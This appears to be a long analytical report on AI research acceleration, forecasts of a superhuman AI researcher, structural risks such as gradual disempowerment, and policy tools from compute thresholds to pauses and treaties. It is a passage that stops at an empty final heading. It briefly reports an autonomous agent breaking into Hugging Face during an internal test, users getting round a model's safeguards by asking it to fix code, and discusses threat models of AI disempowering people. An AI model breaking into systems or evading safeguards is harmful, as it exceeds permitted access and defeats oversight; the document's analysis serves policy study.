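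Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company has to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Because expected progress counts, a company can meet the threshold without measuring its present speed again. Early in November Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

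There is some evidence of acceleration outside Anthropic too. In the research model, a shrinking doubling time is the sign that AI is speeding up its own development. Exponential growth with a constant doubling time is not enough to show this. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a shrinking doubling time for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length, at 80% reliability, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did better than either trend predicted.

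The institute could not tell whether this was a lasting change. The newest models completed almost all of its longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test could hardly measure their abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe a similar difficulty in measuring the abilities that matter for AI research. Shrinking doubling times could also come from more staff, more money or a single good idea, such as training models to reason at length.

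### What the tests leave out

In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which presents what they call early evidence from two case studies. The evidence bears on how fast capability can grow because it concerns whether the research loop can run without people. It is consistent with what METR's researchers heard at Anthropic, that AI mainly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions. Extrapolating from faster assistance to full automation requires assuming that the remaining human work will be automated too. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

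Part of that work is judgement. In Inc. Russia's summary, UK AISI's letter lists three things that could slow progress: too few chips, too little new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. A related skill is choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, which AI forecasters call "research taste". As long as people are better than AI at either skill, they will still limit how fast research can go.

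*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly against reading too much into benchmarks, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam, the author, thinks this is because test designers need tasks a machine can grade, and those tasks are tidier than most work. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his findings and METR's may both be accurate. A company's systems could improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while making much less progress on messy ones.

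### Forecasts that moved by years

In 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July 2027 and make AI research 25 times as fast. An AI researcher vastly better than any human would follow in November and make it 250 times as fast, and superintelligence would arrive in April 2028. The forecasters guessed that humans without AI help would need 19 years to get from the first kind of researcher to the second. That work would take nine months at 25 times the speed and less than one month at 250 times, so it would take roughly four months if the pace rose from one to the other along the way. The estimates were very uncertain. The 19 years could have been 2.3 or 380, and the range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

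Since then the group has moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group assumed a smaller speed-up along the way. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two thirds as fast as it expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

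METR's report changed forecasts a great deal. In their November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. From METR's figures, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its usual rate, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given this less than a 4% chance.

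They estimated the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line, without any further acceleration, gave the second half of 2027. The staff's reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs pointed to late 2027. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027, or somewhat later if they assumed that the speed-up was still small in May.

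The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on data from one company and several on the same METR estimate. If the index of test scores exaggerates Anthropic's progress, they will all give dates that are too early. Lifland and colleagues' model also gave only a 4% chance to a result that then occurred, which is a reason to doubt the model, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong. They were right to update on the best evidence available, but dates that move by years within a few months are a poor basis for any policy that works only if the dates are correct.

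Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below, and warns that some people now treat a real possibility as the most likely outcome. He also points out that recursive self-improvement has no exact starting time. People do less of the work and progress speeds up until it is clear that the process is under way. This makes it harder to write a rule that takes effect when self-improvement begins.

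All these dates concern only the growth of capability, not how many companies will have such a system or what it will have changed outside the laboratory by then.

### One leader or several

METR examined only Anthropic, so its report cannot show that the company is pulling away from the rest. Other developers describe similar gains. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, collects statements from Google. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected this to bring further acceleration over the next year. Executives have an interest in saying so, but together with the figures from OpenAI, their statements suggest that at least three companies are using AI to speed up their research. For now, that looks more like fast growth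 at several companies than a discrete takeoff.

One company can still come to dominate even if AI speeds up several companies at once. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI makes both companies ten times as fast, the leader is still six months ahead, but those six months now contain five years of progress at the old pace. A rival that would once have been slightly behind might then be too far behind to catch up. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows even faster.

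The source of the speed-up therefore affects concentration. If most of it comes from better algorithms, a leader can protect its position by keeping them secret, as Kokotajlo argued. Anthropic gave this sort of reason for its redactions. But algorithms are easy to copy once they leak, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Computing power for experiments is much harder to steal, so if it turns out to be the main limit, the lead will tend to go to whoever owns the most chips.

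Outsiders may also find it hard to tell who is ahead. UK AISI warned in its letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. METR estimated a higher acceleration at Anthropic than the 1.7 the company had published with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the public could not use.

### How soon the world would feel it

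Revenue is one of the quicker signs that AI is affecting people outside the companies that make it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate.

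Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not that they have reorganised their work around it. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument about slow diffusion to general intelligence, and deny that any level of capability will produce sudden effects. Most offices might not notice even the arrival of Lifland and colleagues' superhuman AI researcher. Observer's article estimates that if AI stopped improving today, institutions would still need more than a decade to absorb what people have already deployed.

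MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow but draw a much less comforting conclusion. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and ask the reader to imagine that this had happened after 1925. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people don't think ten times faster when technology advances ten times faster, they also suggest imagining that the century lasted as long as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

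They expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development would still require slow experiments. Official procedures would not automatically speed up either. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

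Narayanan and Kapoor think such delays make AI safer, because they give people time to find mistakes before a technology is widespread. This is true when the slow institution controls the use of AI, as a hospital does when it tests a diagnostic tool for two years before buying it, but not when the institution has to respond to something others are already doing. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law on automated AI research does not slow the research in the meantime, and at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, those two years would bring as much progress as four years at the old rate.

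## How harm arises when no one is at fault

Some harms from technology involve no person to stop or product to fix, which is what institutions usually look for when they want to prevent harm. Dafoe's 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute gives the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. These effects were spread over many people, took decades to appear and were difficult to foresee, and it is hard to blame any of them on one careless engineer or malicious driver.

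People who look only for misuse and accidents tend to stop at the last step before the harm. They ask who abused the technology or which system failed, and then propose ethics guidelines, better engineering or punishment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk to draw attention to earlier causes. If the danger would have been about the same had one person behaved better, something in the situation was producing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

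Technology can create such a situation even when it works as intended. On one account of the First World War, European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians dispute how much the railways mattered.

The situation can also shape the technology. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off its emergency braking, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More skilful engineers might have helped, but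 they would have worked under the same pressure.

Somebody turned off the brake in the Uber case, so it would be odd to say that nobody was at fault. Most disasters involve a mixture of bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives. Structural risk is therefore more useful as an additional question to ask about any disaster than as a separate category of disaster.

### When nuclear forces can no longer hide

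One of the pathways to catastrophe in Dafoe's essay starts with better sensors. It has five steps:

1. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. Submarines and mobile missiles provide it because an enemy cannot find them all.
2. AI gets better at combining satellite images, undersea sensors and other data to track these forces.
3. Their owner begins to fear that a rival could destroy them before it had time to respond.
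4. In a crisis, the owner is then under pressure to escalate early, while it still has weapons to use.
5. The rival can foresee this, which gives it a reason to move first.

The third step might arrive abruptly. Suppose a state has ten submarines, and one survivor is enough to deter an attack. If a rival has a 50% chance of locating each submarine, independently of the others, its chance of locating all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. At 90% for each submarine the chance is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Deterrence could therefore look safe through years of steady improvement in detection and then weaken quickly. It could also fail sooner, because a technique that reveals one submarine may reveal all of them.

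The rival would still have to destroy everything it had found almost at once, and could lose several cities if it made a single mistake, so a deliberate first strike is unattractive even with excellent sensors. But the fourth step requires only that the owner be afraid, and a government may fear a capability its rival does not have. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is.

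Such a war could begin without AI firing a weapon or making an error, and with each government trying only to protect itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a case of rivals cooperating against a danger of this kind. By limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union preserved each other's ability to retaliate. Sensors would be harder to limit, since satellite images and the software used to analyse them have many civilian uses.

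AI could also make a crisis move too fast for leaders to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms that were each sensible on their own drove the American stock market down within minutes. The exchanges halted trading and later unwound some of the trades. Two armies with automated weapons would have no similar authority over them to halt the fighting or reverse its effects.

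### Two firms and a human check

Another of Dafoe's pathways, which he calls value erosion, generalises the worry that developers in a race will cut corners on safety. When something people value makes a competitor slower or more expensive, competition pressures everyone to give it up. Dafoe suggests that global competition may already have eroded privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly.

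Suppose two firms use AI to run purchasing for their clients, and each pays staff to review the system's decisions. A firm that drops review can offer a faster and cheaper service, but it no longer catches some of the system's mistakes. Some of these hurt outsiders, such as small suppliers that the system wrongly blacklists. Assume that each firm without review causes 2 units of harm to outsiders.

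| | Firm A | Firm B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Only A drops it | 7 | 2 | −2 | 7 |
| Both drop it | 5 | 5 | −4 | 6 |

A firm earns 3 more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. It earns 7 instead of 4 if the rival keeps review, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival has dropped it. Both firms therefore drop review, and the total falls from 8 to 6.

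Each firm ends up with 5 instead of 4, and only the outsiders lose. The firms therefore have no reason to agree to restore review, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who both end up worse off and would welcome a binding agreement. The firms also have some reason to lobby against anyone who tries to make them restore it.

A rule that requires review would bring the total back to 8 if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 3. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 12. The rule also has to cover both firms. If they are in different countries and only one country adopts it, the firm that obeys earns 2 while its rival earns 7.

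Liability for harm to outsiders would not end the race. Suppose each firm that drops review must compensate outsiders for the loss of 2 it causes them. A firm that drops review alone now earns 5 instead of 7, which is still more than the 4 it earns if both keep it. If both drop it, each earns 3, which is still more than the 2 a firm would get by keeping review alone. Firms still gain by dropping review because part of the gain comes from taking the rival's customers, and nobody has to compensate the rival. But the firms now have a reason to support a rule requiring review, which they used to oppose, because they would earn 4 each under it instead of 3. Damages above 3 per firm would stop the race even without a rule.

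In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat such races as an old and solvable problem. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all competed at the expense of safety, because others bore much of the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor say the race ends once regulation makes companies bear that cost. The example suggests that making a firm bear the full cost to outsiders may not be enough to end the race when the firm can win a lot of business from its rivals.

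### Does competition reward safety?

A reader of Dafoe's essay objected that competition often improves safety, because customers will pay for safer cars and baby products. He argued that people who did not get safety often had not wanted it. Ford once offered seat belts and a padded dashboard for $27, and only 2% of buyers took them. He also doubted that competition had destroyed privacy, since he thought governments had taken it and consumers had given it away. He agreed that competition would make AI less safe, but he thought this was only because unsafe AI endangers people other than its developers and their customers.

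Dafoe replied that he had meant the safety of the developer and perhaps of the world, not of the customer choosing a product. Competition supplies whatever safety helps a company win, so he suggested using "safety" only for the part that does not improve performance, which companies therefore neglect. As competition intensifies, some companies drop out, and those that remain put more into winning and less into everything else. He added that this can happen even without third parties, since people may rationally accept more danger to themselves to stay in a contest.

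The reply makes the claim more precise but narrower. The firms in the example will pay for checks that stop an AI system from ordering the wrong pumps if customers notice the mistake, but they may drop the checks that protect blacklisted suppliers. Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI developers in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said an assistant that ignores what its users want is a bad product, so the market already pays for a good deal of alignment work. He would therefore put extra effort into problems that the market may not solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims.

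Self-driving cars support the objection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Waymo was the most cautious of four leading companies and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Uber suffered in the market after its car had killed someone, and people could easily see whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media turned out differently. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so customers and courts can't easily attribute that harm to one company.

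### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, shopping and going on strike, and because these systems need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people's work.

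About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that do not. Wages will shrink, and firms will produce less for workers and more for whoever has the money. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. It may also use AI to replace soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. In culture, beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear along with those communities, but ideas that AI systems pass to one another would lack this safeguard.

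Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct each other. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying.

This harm could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system with its owner is not enough to prevent it. Unlike the argument about takeover by one agent, this argument does not require an AI system that seeks power. At first people might be rich but have little say in what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible outcome.

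The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weaker one. Oil revenue lets a government ignore its citizens but does not force it to. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place first. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience does not show what would happen in a state that needs almost none of them.

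In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In the decisive kind, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe that spreads almost everywhere unchecked. In the accumulative kind, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular parts of society. These disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

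Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated news has left people unsure what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. An investigator looking for misuse would find the attackers, but a structural explanation would also cover why a blackout could do so much damage.

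Gradual disempowerment can happen without a collapse like this. Factories and ministries might work better than ever while serving people less and less. The problem is then harder to notice, because growth and crime figures could both look excellent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but because those economies recovered, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

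### Would people let it happen?

Narayanan and Kapoor take many of the same harms seriously, including inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They think these harms matter far more than a takeover if AI is a normal technology, though they consider the harms unlikely to be existential. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers, whereas their own concern is where capitalism is already heading.

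They expect firms to keep people in control partly out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI system makes too many costly mistakes. In the two-firm example, they would deny that a firm gains 3 by dropping review. They may be right about systems that often fail in ways a human reviewer would catch. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better decisions than the reviewer, and the gain from dropping review would then grow with each new model. The two sides disagree partly about how good unsupervised AI will become, and partly about whether the firm or somebody else pays for the remaining errors.

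AI has had little effect on American employment so far, but this is only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, which is about who makes decisions. A manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends still counts as a full-time worker. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that limits the harm. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already tried strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to poison training data. The workers now under threat are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European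 Union perhaps better able than the United States to cushion job losses. He warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself set off serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which human influence declines smoothly everywhere. But it does not show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect companies to use their wealth to shape opinion and automated police to make protest less effective. Both papers argue from theory and history, and neither measures how much influence people have lost or regained.

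Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe had already responded to this metaphor in his academic work, arguing that military and economic competition forces people through the door, and he repeated the argument to 80,000 Hours. His main example is Japan, whose rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them to stop making guns. By his account, Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853, American steamships arrived with cannon that the Japanese could not match, and after about 15 years of upheaval a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

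The case supports both men. Japan refused a powerful technology for generations, so competition does not immediately determine what every society does. But Japan is an island, and its choice lasted only until a stronger country interfered. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army today would be in a similar position if its rivals did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect national limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless other countries adopt them too.

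## Whom and what institutions would oversee

Only a handful of companies could soon build a machine agent that outmatches everyone else, so a regulator could get to know all of them. Nobody could list everyone behind a danger that comes from millions of interacting systems, or from the way a whole society uses a technology. Dafoe's advice to concentrate on the likely builders therefore suits a risk from one agent. In his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that existing institutions matter more when the risk is more spread out, though it may be just as large.

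An oversight scheme must specify whom it covers, who the overseer is, when the overseer intervenes and what triggers the intervention. The three perspectives differ on all four points. On timing, for example, the superintelligence perspective implies intervening before anyone can buy access to a model, the AI ecology perspective while AI systems are interacting, and the general-purpose technology perspective when a firm puts AI to a particular use.

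### The few companies that might build it

From the superintelligence perspective, checks that begin at release may come too late, yet most existing rules first apply around then. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring, after developers have made the main design choices.

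To act earlier, an overseer needs some sign that a model will be unusually capable before anyone can test it. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. For a typical language model, this is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

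A developer can estimate this total before training starts, and a rule based on it exempts most companies. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days and cost about $140 million. Few organisations can afford a run that size, and it would be hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, set its threshold at 10^26.

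Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from a Chinese technology news site, summarises the argument of McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, that this threshold will miss capable models and that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

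A lower threshold would not solve the problem for long. If efficiency improves ninefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.1 × 10^25 next year and 1.2 × 10^24 the year after. Cutting the threshold tenfold therefore makes up for about one year of progress (ln 10 / ln 9 = 1.05). Each cut would also cover more companies that do nothing dangerous, since a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million on the assumptions above.

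Compute thresholds can still be useful despite the disclosure. Kaplan's statement was about most of the year's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. If so, a threshold might still apply to the first model to reach a new level of ability but miss the models that soon match it with less compute.

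### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the tokens that really come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its pretraining loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits on loss, and not go below each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is lower the better a model predicts the next token, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A company could not escape such a limit by training more efficiently, because loss measures how well the model predicts, however much training that took.

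Loss can also show a change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while its reasoning model o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

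Comparing companies is also difficult. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the data and on how text is divided into tokens. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which its rivals do not have. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. This is sensible, but a developer can work out the number of operations before the model exists, unlike any of these measures.

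### Regulating companies instead of models

Each of these triggers applies to one model at a time. Entity-based regulation instead places duties on the company. The rationale is that a company develops all its models, including those it never releases, with the same staff, security and habits. A developer also stays covered if it learns to train models with a tenth of the computation.

The regulator still has to decide which companies to cover. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would set requirements in tiers based on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model above the threshold, and it places heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, on those with annual revenue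 above $500 million.

A company's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its AI is. A start-up with excellent researchers and no customers could build a powerful model, while a large company might sell no AI riskier than a customer-service chatbot. A regulator could cover companies that meet either a size test or a capability test, but legislators often require both to avoid burdening companies unnecessarily.

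Such wording can also matter in the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt a new system during its first year on sale. At the chip prices assumed above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The same money will buy more as chips improve, so the cost threshold would weaken even faster than one fixed in operations.

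The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

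Officials in California have proposed regulating the use of AI systems to do AI research within companies. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the plan would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to this work. It would also allow emergency shutdown orders and put major companies under continuing independent evaluation. Regulators could apply the cap without predicting how capable the next model will be. But inspectors would have to distinguish between an AI system doing research and one helping a person do it, and in most laboratories the same system does both on the same day.

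### Evaluators, licences and pauses

Whatever triggers oversight, someone has to see what happens inside the company, because even its published reports can be hard to check from outside. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

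Proposals to place permanent evaluators inside AI companies differ in whom the evaluators work for. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three congressional proposals. The SAFE AI Act would send government evaluators into the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. Under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, the companies hire their own outside auditors.

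An auditor who is chosen and paid by an AI company has a reason not to upset it. Civil servants do not depend on the company for work, but the government has to find enough people who understand frontier models and will accept a public salary. Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could extend independent monitoring to companies that do not volunteer for it.

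A licensing system would let officials stop a release, whereas evaluators can only report a danger. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Because coverage depends on tested ability, a low training cost does not exempt a model, but outsiders cannot see the threshold.

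The administration went further in practice later in June, when it used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Both were still down a week later, according to thezvi in *AI #173*. Officials had learned that people could get round Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix code, since a fix also reveals the weakness, and they wanted Anthropic to prevent this before Fable returned. Thezvi thinks Anthropic can't do so without making the model worse at programming. Developers thus faced something close to a licensing requirement, but without published criteria. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect put the administration's existing practice into law.

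A pause delays training or use even if no particular model has been found unsafe. In November, Amodei proposed that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently banning superintelligence. Kyler's *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (2026) explains that their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safeguards in place.

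Outsiders cannot check a pause that a company declares for itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. Anthropic has also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, but it decides which work counts as safety. The article treats this as a reason for cynicism, but it is also a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could see the dates and the experiments.

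### Slowing down alone or by treaty

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate AI without waiting for China to agree, because an American pause might not let China catch up. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from American models' outputs, published methods and proven shortcuts. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. The article also predicts that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimates assume that Chinese developers will keep needing American examples, but they have good reason to try to become less dependent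 on them.

Many proposed treaties would depend on inspectors watching large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants. backslashN worried that Anthropic's low figures undermine this approach. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic discoveries public, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. But each tenfold gain in efficiency shrinks the required cluster to a tenth of its size. Two such gains would cut the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations to 290, few enough for a company to keep in one room.

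Dafoe thought international control was among the most important problems in AI governance, but he predicted that almost any blueprint written years ahead would fail. The serious American plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear weapons depended on particular officials and on relations with the Soviet Union, neither of which anyone could have foreseen long before. Similarly, an AI treaty drafted in 2024 around a threshold of 10^26 operations would already need rewriting. Dafoe still recommended planning, because it produces people who know the subject when negotiations begin.

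### Identity, records and brakes for agents

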